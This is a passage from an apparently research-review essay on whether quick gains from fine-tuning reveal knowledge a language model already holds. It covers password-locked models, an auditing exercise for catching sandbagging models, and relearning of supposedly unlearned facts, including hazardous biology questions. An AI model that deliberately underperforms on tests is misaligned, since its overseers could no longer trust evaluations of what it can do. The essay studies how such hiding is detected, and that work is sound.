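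The training method makes a large difference. When they trained the same 13 parameters by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the model reached only 83%, and with 120 parameters it reached 84%. They hypothesize that a worked solution contains many incidental choices of wording, which the model has no way to separate from the details that matter. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit records whether the attempt succeeded. An experimenter who had tried only supervised fine-tuning would have concluded that much more had to be added to the model.

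### Mathematical reasoning as the disputed case

Researchers have found the most striking gains from the least training in math, where they also disagree most about the cause. LIMO and s1, two projects from 2025, are the usual examples for supervised fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite both as evidence that adaptation takes remarkably little data. Morris and colleagues cite LIMO as showing that a thousand examples are enough to train a model to reason, and they cite another study in which reinforcement learning worked, in certain settings, with a single training problem. Lambert's reservation about LIMO, as about LIMA, is that a small dataset can change a model a great deal without being all the model needs.

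A single problem contains too little to teach a model mathematics, so most of the skill must come from somewhere else. But in reinforcement learning, one problem can provide many pieces of information, because the model can attempt it thousands of times and each reward gives some evidence about which approaches succeed.

Experimenters have reported that some Qwen models improve on math benchmarks even when they are trained with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the models any math. Training must have made the models do more of something they already did that happens to help. If correct rewards improve a model about as much as random ones, a researcher has little reason to think the correct rewards taught it anything.

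Training without correct labels gives similar evidence outside reinforcement learning. The best method in the Alignment Forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* starts from a model's own predictions, uses them as examples for the next round, and enforces logical consistency among them. With about 2,000 training examples, repeated fine-tuning in this way recovered 91–99% of the improvement that correct labels brought. With about 30,000, it recovered a smaller share, because correct labels had improved the models further. So the early gains seem to be mostly elicitation, while a large set of correct labels also adds something the model couldn't supply itself.

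Contamination complicates the results on Qwen. If a model's pretraining data included a benchmark's problems, a little training could improve its score by helping it recall the answers. That would still be latent knowledge, but of particular answers rather than how to reason. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, but also that the two families differ in design and in other details of pretraining. Freshly written problems, like those Raghavendra and colleagues used to check Llama 3, test reasoning better than a public benchmark that may have leaked into the pretraining data.

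The size of the model matters too. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on just 29 reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions) from DeepSeek R1. The version with 32 billion parameters recovered substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out text improved. They had become better at predicting reasoning traces without solving many more problems, so loss alone would have been a misleading measure of progress.

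The paper suggests that reasoning may be partly latent in larger models. It also reports that training a small adapter was enough to substantially improve a 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger model's advantage isn't simply that training can change more parameters. But larger models may also be better at learning from 29 examples, which would produce the same result even if what they had stored was no different. Either explanation could also account for Morris and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer trained parameters.

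The smaller models may have failed because supervised fine-tuning on 29 traces was the wrong way to bring out what they could do. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct is the same model that gained ten points on average when reinforcement learning trained just 13 parameters. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with small adapters to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning performance by more than 20%. The model then solved 43.33% of AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt, and the best run cost $9 for training and testing.

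### A short program can contain a lesson

Short programs often work by making the model learn. A prompt with worked examples relies on the model's ability to pick up a pattern from them, and a program with compressed training data fine-tunes the model on that data. Task complexity counts only the program's length, not what the model learns while the program runs. A better learner needs fewer examples to reach the same score, so its program is shorter even if it has never encountered the task.

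By definition, this counts toward the model's I. If the task is complex enough to allow savings, the informed model and the quick learner could have the same I.

A program could contain the rules of a board game, without any example games, and have a neural network play against itself until it became good. The rules might take a few thousand bits and the practice a month of computing, but task complexity doesn't limit how long the program can run. So the short program wouldn't show that the network already knew anything about the game.

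Tiny adapters are better evidence in one respect, because their training ends before the test begins and the model no longer has to learn the task from examples during the test. But 208 bits can still specify something new, such as the size of the shift in clerks' code. A model that already had a general procedure for shifting letters might need only that number. Similarly, a few trained parameters might specify how to combine abilities that a model had never used together.

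Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using I to judge whether releasing a model's weights would make a dangerous task easier. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the savings come from stored knowledge or fast learning. But program length doesn't include the work of finding the program. They searched with large training sets and many settings, and someone without those resources might never find the 4,358-bit program.

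Arbitrary facts, such as Grünberg's birth year, are again the exception. If a task asks for the birth years of 10,000 people, with a hundred equally likely years for each, the answers contain about 66,000 bits. If a 4,000-bit program gets them all right with a model's help, at least 62,000 bits must have come from the model's weights. GSM8K has no such minimum, because its answers can be worked out from its questions.

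## Does learning speed give the right answer when the truth is known?

To find out how far learning speed can be trusted, researchers need models whose knowledge they have established in some other way. Some question a model thoroughly about a set of facts before training it on them. Others take an ability that a model certainly has and hide it. (A third group deletes facts and then teaches some of them back, which the next section covers.)

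### Facts that a model half knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted tens of thousands of facts by how well PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, knew them before fine-tuning. They asked the model about each fact with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more sampled at random from its predictions, for a total of 170 answers per fact.

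| Category | Most probable answer | Random answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with all ten prompts | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Right at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? |

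They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 facts, half of them Unknown and half from the other three categories. Each of the 12 kinds of question had the same split, so the comparison isn't between easy questions about countries and hard ones about birthplaces. After 50 passes through the data, the model could recite every answer, but it learned the Unknown facts much more slowly. When its accuracy on separate questions peaked, typically after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned most of the known facts and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones.

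*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1. The experiment used only the two extreme categories, HighlyKnown and Unknown, with 8,000 facts from each. The models answered almost all the HighlyKnown questions correctly within one or two passes and learned the Unknown facts afterwards.

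The models had little left to learn about the HighlyKnown facts, because they could already answer those questions when the prompt included a few examples. Kaplan and colleagues interpret the early gains as the models learning the question-and-answer format. In an experiment that supports this, they trained only the attention layers of the smallest model, and it reached 94.6% on the HighlyKnown facts in its training data and 1.0% on the Unknown ones. Training all the layers gave 99.0% and 94.6%. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that adapters on attention layers store relatively little. Kaplan and colleagues propose restricted training as a way to avoid factual errors, but it might also be a good test for stored facts, since it brings out old ones and teaches almost no new ones. It is unclear whether it would work for skills.

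Most of the known facts in these experiments weren't latent, because the model's ordinary answers often showed them. The WeaklyKnown category comes closest to latent knowledge, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) studied facts of this kind in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs of disease that gives each term a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (a loss of coordination). Before training, the most probable answer from Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) was right for only 22 of 800 terms. They also drew 50 random answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of it if at least one was right. Then they trained an adapter on all 800 codes for 20 passes and recorded when the model first gave each code correctly.

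| | Latent terms | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Average passes to first correct answer | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Peak rate of learning | 21.1% of terms per pass, at pass 2 | 9.7% of terms per pass, at pass 4 |
| Learned after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |

Stronger latent knowledge also went with faster learning. Latent terms that came out right in at least 10% of the random answers took one pass to learn on average, while the other latent terms took 3.4.

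Few of these latent terms can have been lucky guesses. The vocabulary has 18,961 terms, so 50 random picks from its codes would include the right one about 0.3% of the time, while the averages imply that roughly 7% of the terms were latent. A model that favors common codes would be right more often than random picks, but probably not 7% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues' questions are easier to guess. Their model's most probable answers about Scott McGrew's work included film director and actor, and its random answers included musician and the right one, journalist. The model may have known something about McGrew, or it may just have been listing common occupations.

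Latent facts also tend to concern things that people write about often, which could itself make them easier to learn. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi therefore adjusted for how often each term and code appears in biomedical papers and how many diseases experts have linked to it. After the adjustment, latent knowledge still multiplied the rate at which the model learned the remaining terms by about 2.7, averaged over the training run. They call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but that ranking is uncertain. The second strongest, the number of linked diseases, multiplied the rate by 2.4 for each standard deviation, and there is no natural way to compare one standard deviation with a yes-or-no label.

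They also ran a test in which training could hardly have supplied the answers. They trained the model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a similar vocabulary for what genes do, and tested it on 379 others that it had previously got wrong. It got 22 of these right at some point during training, and the 22 were concentrated among the terms with latent knowledge. Knowing one term's code is little help in guessing another's, so this looks like elicitation. The test doesn't involve learning speed, but it is good evidence that the latent-knowledge label reflects a real difference between terms.

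### Is the label independent of learning speed?

All three groups of researchers labeled the facts before fine-tuning, using only the model's answers to prompts, so the labels didn't depend on how quickly the model learned each fact. Gekhman and colleagues also checked the Unknown label. After they fine-tuned the model on other facts, it answered no more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. This figure was higher when they used fewer than ten prompts to assign the labels, which suggests that more known facts were mislabeled as Unknown.

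The researchers considered using invented facts, which a model can't know beforehand, but decided against it because these might behave differently from real ones. Facts about invented people are a poor stand-in for most new facts, which are usually about subjects that already appear in the model's training data. Training a model on a false claim about a real person, such as that Barack Obama was born in London, means overwriting the right answer, which is a different task from learning something new.

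The labels and the learning speeds both depend on the probability that the model gives the right answer before training. If a code appears once in 50 random answers, its probability is about 2%, and the loss on it is about 5.6 bits. If the model spread its guesses evenly over all 18,961 codes, the loss would be 14.2 bits. Latent facts therefore start with a lower loss and, as expected, are learned faster. The experiments confirm that this advantage persists in real fine-tuning, which was not guaranteed. But they can't show that learning speed would reveal knowledge that random sampling had missed, and an evaluator who can find a fact by sampling 50 answers doesn't need to train the model.

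In these experiments, a difference in general learning ability can't explain why the model learned the latent facts faster, because the same model learned both kinds of fact in the same training run.

### Abilities that researchers hid

Sampling can't find everything a model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities from ordinary prompts by training each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so researchers don't have to infer it from sampling or learning speed.

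Their main experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and four tasks: programming, competition math, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They fine-tuned the locked models, without the password, on up to 512 good answers, repeating the same answers many times. On every task except MMLU, 4 answers worked nearly as well as 512. In programming and math, those 4 answers brought the models close to their scores with the password. On MMLU, it took a few hundred answers to recover most of the hidden performance.

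Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more examples because each one contains less information and is easier to memorize. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, so four MMLU answers carry at most 8, while a single computer program can carry hundreds. A rule that counts an ability as already present only if the model succeeds within ten examples would therefore have missed the ability the model already had on MMLU.

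The quality of the examples mattered as much as their number. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they could with the password, and more examples didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from one of Anthropic's safety tests, in which the company fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier version of the model. When the task was to explain coding mistakes, the locked model scored lower than it did with the password, even after training on high-quality examples. The gap closed when the examples came from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate, so the other high-quality examples were probably too different from anything the locked model would write.

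As a control, researchers fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers, which the models were already imitating. Those answers contain no information about how to do the tasks well, yet performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Evidently, some of the hidden ability came out just because training disturbed the lock. This effect was too small, compared with the effect of good examples, to explain the main result.

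The amount of data needed to unlock an ability also depended on how it was hidden. In a toy task that applied a series of simple functions to numbers, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the abilities they hid may have been unusually easy to bring out, because they had trained the models to perform well whenever the password was present. They expect a model that underperforms for innocent reasons to need more examples.

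These results show that a little training usually brings out an ability of this kind, but it can fail. They don't show how often a model without the ability would improve just as fast, because every locked model had it.

### Ordinary models that also improve

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic. A team of testers received five models and had to work out which ones were sandbagging, meaning that they performed below their true ability on tests. Two of the models were sandbagging, and as in the earlier experiments, a password that the testers didn't have brought out their full performance.

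In the last phase, the testers could train the models. For each test, they took one correct solution by Claude Opus 4 to a problem the model had struggled with, trained the model on it many times, and kept the version that scored highest on the test. This brought out the full ability of the one sandbagging model they tried it on. They ran out of time to try it on the hacking puzzles that the other model did poorly on, but a later analysis found that training on one example raised that model's score on them by 35 percentage points.

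However, some ordinary models improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the testers still wrongly believed it was sandbagging. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), which they knew was ordinary, gained 10 points on a group of reasoning problems from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Keeping the highest-scoring version probably inflated all of these gains somewhat, because scores vary by chance during training.

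Tic-tac-toe produced the most dramatic false alarm. After training on a single winning game, most of the models, including ordinary ones, won nearly every time. Their opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the game it had trained on. The training taught the models something new, and one example was enough because it contained the entire solution, just as one encoded word contains the rule of clerks' code.

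Llama's 10-point gain probably has a different explanation. Training it on a single programming solution raised its score on the reasoning problems by as much as training it on one of those problems. A programming solution is unlikely to teach much about the reasoning problems, so Llama could probably already do better, and any good example helped it answer more carefully or in the right format. If so, the gain correctly indicated latent ability but wrongly suggested sandbagging.

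The size of a gain from training is also a poor guide to how much a model was hiding. On the hacking puzzles, the password raised the sandbagging model's score by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by 35. At least 22 of those 35 points must have come from something other than removing the sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues say that the exercise can't provide error rates, because it involved only ten models, including those from a practice round, and a single team of testers. It does show that ordinary models can gain 10 points from one example. If the testers had ignored gains of that size, they would have cleared both ordinary models on the science and reasoning tests. But they could also have missed a real case, because the rules counted a model as sandbagging if the password raised its score by as little as 10 points.

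### How far should a fast gain move an evaluator?

A test of this kind has two error rates that matter. Its sensitivity is the share of models with the ability that show a fast gain. Its false-positive rate is the share of models without the ability that show one anyway. Bayes' rule combines them with the odds that the evaluator would have given before the test:

odds after a fast gain = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

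Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models that all fail a task, and 20 of them have the ability. If the sensitivity is 90%, 18 of those 20 will show a fast gain. If the false-positive rate is 30%, 24 of the other 80 will too. So of the 42 models with a fast gain, 18 already had the ability, or 43%. The evaluator should take a fast gain seriously, because it more than doubles the probability from 20%, but the model still probably lacked the ability.

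In the next table, only the false-positive rate changes. The sensitivity stays at 90% and the starting probability at 20%. All the figures are invented.

| False-positive rate | Probability of the ability after a fast gain | Probability after no fast gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 3% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 80% | 22% | 11% |

A fast gain is strong evidence of the ability if the false-positive rate is 5%, but almost no evidence if the rate is 80%, even though the test detects nine out of ten models that have the ability in both cases. Greenblatt and colleagues' results bear mainly on sensitivity, so an evaluator can't use them to determine which row of the table applies, however good they are.

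Starting probabilities matter just as much, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's disease terms show. The model had latent knowledge of only about 7% of the terms. On the fourth pass, it learned at most 21.1% of these latent terms and about 9.7% of the rest. Out of every 100 terms, it therefore learned at most one or two latent ones and about nine others on that pass. A term learned then had at most about a 14% chance of having been latent, even though the fourth pass was early compared with the overall average of 10.8.

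Running more tests can raise the chance of a false positive. If an evaluator tries ten unrelated tasks with a false-positive rate of 10% on each, a model with none of the abilities has about a 65% chance of showing at least one fast gain. Repeating the test on similar tasks doesn't provide independent confirmation, because a model that learns one of them quickly for reasons other than already having the ability will probably learn the others quickly too.

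The false-positive rate also depends on the model. Without prior knowledge, the slow learner from the clerks' code example would almost never show a fast gain, but the quick learner would show one on any task whose rule is clear from a few examples. An evaluator who estimated the quick learner's rate from models like the slow learner would be using the top row of the table instead of the bottom row, and the estimate would be too low.

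## Does relearning some facts bring back the others?

Someone who quickly relearns a forgotten list may have kept part of it in memory, or may just be good at learning lists. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. Neural network researchers later got around it by retraining a network on some of the lost material and testing it on the rest.

### Savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), reported how he memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and timed himself memorizing the same lists again. He thought that learning left behind "hidden but yet existent dispositions" even when he could no longer recite a list, and that the time he saved would measure them:

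savings = (L − Lₜ) / L

L is the time needed to learn a list from nothing, and Lₜ is the time needed to relearn it after a delay *t*. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) gives figures from one of Ebbinghaus's experiments. A set of six unfamiliar lists took him 1,270 seconds to learn, while a set he had read through 64 times the day before took 454, a saving of 816 seconds, or 64%. In his main experiment, where he learned every list fully the first time, he saved about a third of the work after one day and a fifth after a month. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports similar results from one person who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

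Murre and Chessa prove that savings equal the fraction of a memory's strength that survives, if strength grows in proportion to study time. Ebbinghaus's figures fit this assumption closely. Language models rarely learn at a constant rate, so a model that relearns a task in 60% fewer steps has not necessarily kept 60% of the memory's strength.

A more basic objection is that people get better at memorizing syllables with practice, which accounts for some of the savings. Ebbinghaus practiced for a long time beforehand to limit this. The psychologist Thomas Nelson devised a better control in 1971, and *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes and uses it. Volunteers learn pairs such as 17 and QUEEN, and return weeks later. The experimenter leaves half of the pairs that a volunteer has forgotten unchanged, and shuffles the numbers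 and nouns of the other half. The volunteer then learns both halves in the same session. Because the numbers and nouns in both halves are equally familiar, any advantage for the unchanged pairs must come from a memory of which noun went with which number.

Groninger and Groninger's 35 students came back after two to four weeks. The experimenters picked out the pairs that a student could neither recall nor match up on a recognition test, and showed the unchanged and shuffled versions once each. The students then recalled 38.3% of the unchanged pairs and 25.3% of the shuffled ones, so a memory trace too weak for recall or recognition still helped with relearning. But because they learned a quarter of the shuffled pairs without that help, about two-thirds of the unchanged pairs they got right would probably have been right anyway, and nobody can tell which ones.

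Traces like these may last for decades. In 1954 Richard Atkinson memorized sequences of adjectives so that he could score the participants in his dissertation experiments. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) gave him new lists 67 years later, with half of the words in their old order and half in a scrambled one. On average he anticipated 2.9 words correctly in the old order and 1.6 in the scrambled order. He did not know that the words came from his dissertation. The researchers, who include Atkinson, call the result anecdotal.

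### Getting back what nobody retrained

Nelson's volunteers saw every unchanged pair again before the final test. In Hinton and Plaut's (1987) *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, an artificial neural network learned one set of associations and then a second set, which damaged its memory of the first. When the network retrained on part of the first set, its performance also improved on the rest of that set, which it had not seen again.

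A small network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this can happen. Its answer to question A is w₁ + w₂, which should be 3, and its answer to question B is w₁, which should be 2. The network learns both facts with weights of 2 and 1. Later learning changes the weights to 3 and 3, so the answers become 6 and 3. Retraining on A alone lowers both weights equally, because both contribute equally to the error, until each is 1.5 and the answer to A is 3 again. The answer to B is now 1.5, so its error has dropped from 1 to 0.5, even though the network wasn't retrained on B and the answer to A does not imply the answer to B. After some disturbances to the weights, retraining on A would not reduce the error on B, but averaged over random disturbances, it halves the squared error on B.

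*Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (2007) explains that relearning some associations brings back others because each association is spread over all the connections in the network. Relearning some therefore pulls all the weights back toward their old values. The paper also describes an experiment that found the effect in people. Participants learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard and partly forgot them, and relearning some of the positions brought back others.

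Relearning some associations can bring back the others if the network forgot because its weights drifted at random, but Stone and Jupp (2008) prove in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* that it makes the others worse if the weights shrank toward zero. Yet if every weight had shrunk by half, doubling them all would restore every association. A network can therefore fail to recover the other associations while still holding all the information about them.

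### Has unlearning removed the facts?

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model forget chosen material, such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. Training a new model without the material would be sure to work, but it costs too much for a large language model, so developers adjust the existing one. The adjusted model then fails questions about the material, and the developers need to know whether the information is gone or only latent.

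Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining a different history. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, models would have learned that year and would have slightly different parameters. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the parameters it leaves behind give no clue to which year was right. In symbols,

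I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, U(θ) stands for the parameters after unlearning, and I is mutual information.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model. Researchers often measure savings instead, by counting how many training steps or examples a model needs to relearn the material. Deeb and Roger object that this measure has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many steps would show that the information was gone rather than hidden. Some unlearning methods also deliberately slow down fine-tuning, so a model could relearn slowly even if it still had the information.

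Their own test uses facts that do not imply one another. They make a model unlearn all of them, retrain it on a random four-fifths, and ask it about the remaining fifth. Correct answers must then come from the model's parameters, as with Grünberg's birth year.

Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to assign lower probability to the unwanted text while preserving its predictions on other text. RMU disrupts the model's activations when it processes the unwanted material. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The main results come from runs in which the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep.

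| Dataset | What the model should forget | Recovery on the held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | When major events of the 20th century happened | At least 88% |
| MMLU | Exam questions, in categories that share little information | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on hazardous subjects, with overlapping ones filtered out | At least 88% |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people, which the model first learned by fine-tuning | High for RMU, under 35% for the other two methods |

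The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Giving both models the same practice with multiple-choice questions is a sensible precaution, but the ratio overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80%, a model that guesses among four options scores 25%, which gives it a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the way from guessing to the original score and so still most of the information.

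### Why a quick learner cannot fake it

When the facts are independent, an evaluator can calculate the false-positive rate instead of estimating it. Each held-out set contained 157 four-option questions, so a model that guesses gets about 39 right and has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting more than 60, however good it is at learning. Even the quick learner, which can work out all of clerks' code from one encoded word, can't use 628 invented birthdays to predict anyone else's.

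Deeb and Roger checked this by giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays. It scored 31.2% on the held-out people, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but this was the highest of several attempts.

A model that has lost the date of a battle may still work out roughly when it happened from what it knows about the war, so guesses on the Years dataset could beat 25%. The invented birthdays are the only facts in the table that are certain to be independent of one another. On those, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate under 35%, which means the models scored under 35%, hardly better than the model that had never seen the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, in a way that is easy to reverse. If so, researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts will overestimate how well it removes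 facts learned in pretraining.

The test did find hidden birthdays in another experiment, where the researchers knew the information was still there. They first taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

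The best comparison is a model that never saw the material, and training one is practical when the network is small. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn a set of unusual airplane pictures, and their accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%. They then trained the classifiers further on only the remaining images. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without those pictures stayed at 50% after the same further training, so the further training alone can't explain the 50-point gain.

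This comparison was uninformative for typical pictures, because the unlearned classifiers behaved much like the one trained from scratch. Presumably any decent classifier recognizes a typical airplane whether or not it has seen that picture. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that forgotten pictures were harder to bring back if unlearning had moved the weights far from their original values, which fits the explanation of Hinton and Plaut's effect.

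### Topic or sentence form?

Retraining doesn't revive all lost material equally, and researchers disagree about what the retraining text must share with that material. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, emphasize how closely the two are related. They made a model memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. After fine-tuning on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the excerpt, the model could again reproduce passages word for word.

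The researchers examined the effect more closely with lists of first names that contained the pair "Anthony Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced that pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared in the retraining text, and tested whether the model would continue with "Mark". It did so for every prompt when the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, for 23% of prompts when it had occurred three times, and for none when it had occurred once. The last result suggests that the retraining did not simply teach the model to say "Mark".

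Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. They first reexamined BLUR, a benchmark whose creators had concluded that text on the same topic restores the most. BLUR's on-topic datasets were often larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best score at any point, most of the advantage disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, meaningless "lorem ipsum" text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

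Their main experiment used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They made a model unlearn ten of the authors and then tested it on questions such as the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One retraining set contained questions about other facts, such as where the same ten authors were born, and so included their names. The other contained questions about the names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions. In one comparison, retraining on the first set restored none of the missing names, even after many steps, while retraining on the second restored names after a few steps, although that set included none of the missing names.

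Yoon and colleagues explain this by comparing the losses on different parts of each answer. Unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrase that introduces an author's name, and affected the name itself less. Retraining on the same phrase with other people's names restored the phrase, and the model then produced the missing name again.

One of Hu and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. In the experiment with first names, English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it only 9% of the time, the same as gibberish, so the name alone was not enough. But the evidence for sentence form comes mainly from TOFU, where the questions follow rigid templates and the model learned the answers by fine-tuning. The evidence from BLUR is weaker. Yoon and colleagues measure similarity by how many characters must change to turn one sentence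 into another, and the three Harry Potter datasets score between 0.18 and 0.19. These similar scores may help explain why the datasets worked about equally well, but such a narrow range can't show that form causes recovery.

On either account, the authors' names were in the parameters all along, so the dispute matters most when a test finds nothing. An evaluator who had retrained the model only on text about the missing authors could have wrongly concluded that the names were gone. Deeb and Roger's test is less likely to lead to this mistake because its retraining questions have the same format as its test questions.

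The same caution applies to the remedy Yoon and colleagues propose, which is to paraphrase the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning it. After 50 steps of unlearning on paraphrases, retraining on the other authors' names no longer brought anything back. They take this as a sign of more robust forgetting. But paraphrasing also cut the similarity between the unlearned questions and the retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. By their own theory, this made the retraining set much worse at reviving hidden names, so the names might still be in the model.

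### When the score recovers but the knowledge does not

A multiple-choice score can rise for several reasons. In 2026 a researcher took six unlearned versions of Llama 3 that did badly on questions about hazardous biology and fine-tuned them on math problems from GSM8K. One version's score on the biology questions rose from 28% to 70%, close to the original model's 73%. Its score on general exam questions fell slightly, so that version had not just become better at exams. Another version's biology score rose from 26% to 54%, but its general score rose too, from 25% to 55%. Unlearning had apparently damaged that model so badly that it was guessing at everything, and the math training repaired it.

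The same researcher also raised some scores without any training, by blocking part of the models' activations, and then read two of the models' explanations for answers that had changed. Only 40% of one model's explanations and 47% of the other's actually supported the correct answer. The rest contradicted it, made no sense or were irrelevant. On questions that the models had answered correctly all along, the figures were 63% and 60%, so the unlearning caused much of the incoherence. A smaller check after the math training found a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues found a related gap in a model unlearned with RMU, which easily regained its multiple-choice score but not its ability to complete sentences. Asking for the answer itself is a stricter test than multiple choice, because a lucky guess is much less likely.

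Unlearning can also disrupt a model's ability to handle a question format, and retraining then restores that ability. This doesn't undermine the test when the facts are arbitrary. But if some of the answer options are implausible, a model that has relearned to rule them out will score above chance without knowing the fact.

A more direct problem is that retraining can leak answers to other questions. If two questions depend on the same information and one is in the retraining set, the model learns the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger filtered the questions on hazardous subjects for this reason, and because some tested skills instead of facts.

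They say that their method does not cover skills such as coding, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that don't help with one another. Someone who relearns how to write a loop in one program can write one in the next. To tell whether a model already had such a skill, an evaluator still has to rely on how fast the model learns it, and so needs to know how fast an equally able model without the skill would learn it.

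## Can a strong learner without the knowledge learn just as fast?

A short calculation shows that an ideal learner with no experience of a task can master it as quickly as one with long experience, provided both gave the right rule the same weight beforehand. The effect is weaker and less regular in experiments with real networks.

### What an uncertain start costs

An ideal learner that follows Bayes' rule starts with a list of possible rules and gives each one a prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1. It predicts each label by averaging the rules' predictions according to their weights, and then shifts weight toward the rules that predicted well. Let *w* be the prior weight of the true rule. The probability that the learner gives to a whole sequence of labels is

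P(labels) = Σ *w*ᵣ × Pᵣ(labels) ≥ *w* × P_true(labels)

where the sum runs over all the rules *r*. The inequality holds because the true rule is one of the terms in the sum and no term is negative. Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the probabilities into code lengths and reverses the inequality:

L(learner) ≤ L(knower) + log₂ (1/*w*)

Here L(knower) is the code length for someone who used the true rule from the start. If a learner gave the true rule a weight of 1/2, its code length is therefore at most 1 bit longer than the knower's. With a weight of 1/1,024, it is at most 10 bits longer, however many labels there are.

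In the earlier parity puzzle, the learner has to work out which of 20 switches are on a secret list. If noise flips 10% of the labels, even the knower needs 469 bits for a thousand labels, and a learner with *w* = 1/16 needs at most 473.

### Three learners and twenty switches

Suppose the secret list contains only the first switch, and there is no noise. Three ideal learners try the puzzle.

| Learner | Background | Weight of the true rule | Total cost |
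|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Treats all 2²⁰ possible lists as equally likely | 1/1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| Veteran | Has solved many puzzles by the same setter, who uses only 16 lists | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| Minimalist | Has never seen a switch puzzle, but favors rules that are short to state | 1/16 | 4 bits |

The minimalist's preference for short rules has a respectable precedent in Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. The theory roughly halves a rule's weight for every extra bit needed to write the rule down, so a rule with a 4-bit description gets a weight of about 1/16.

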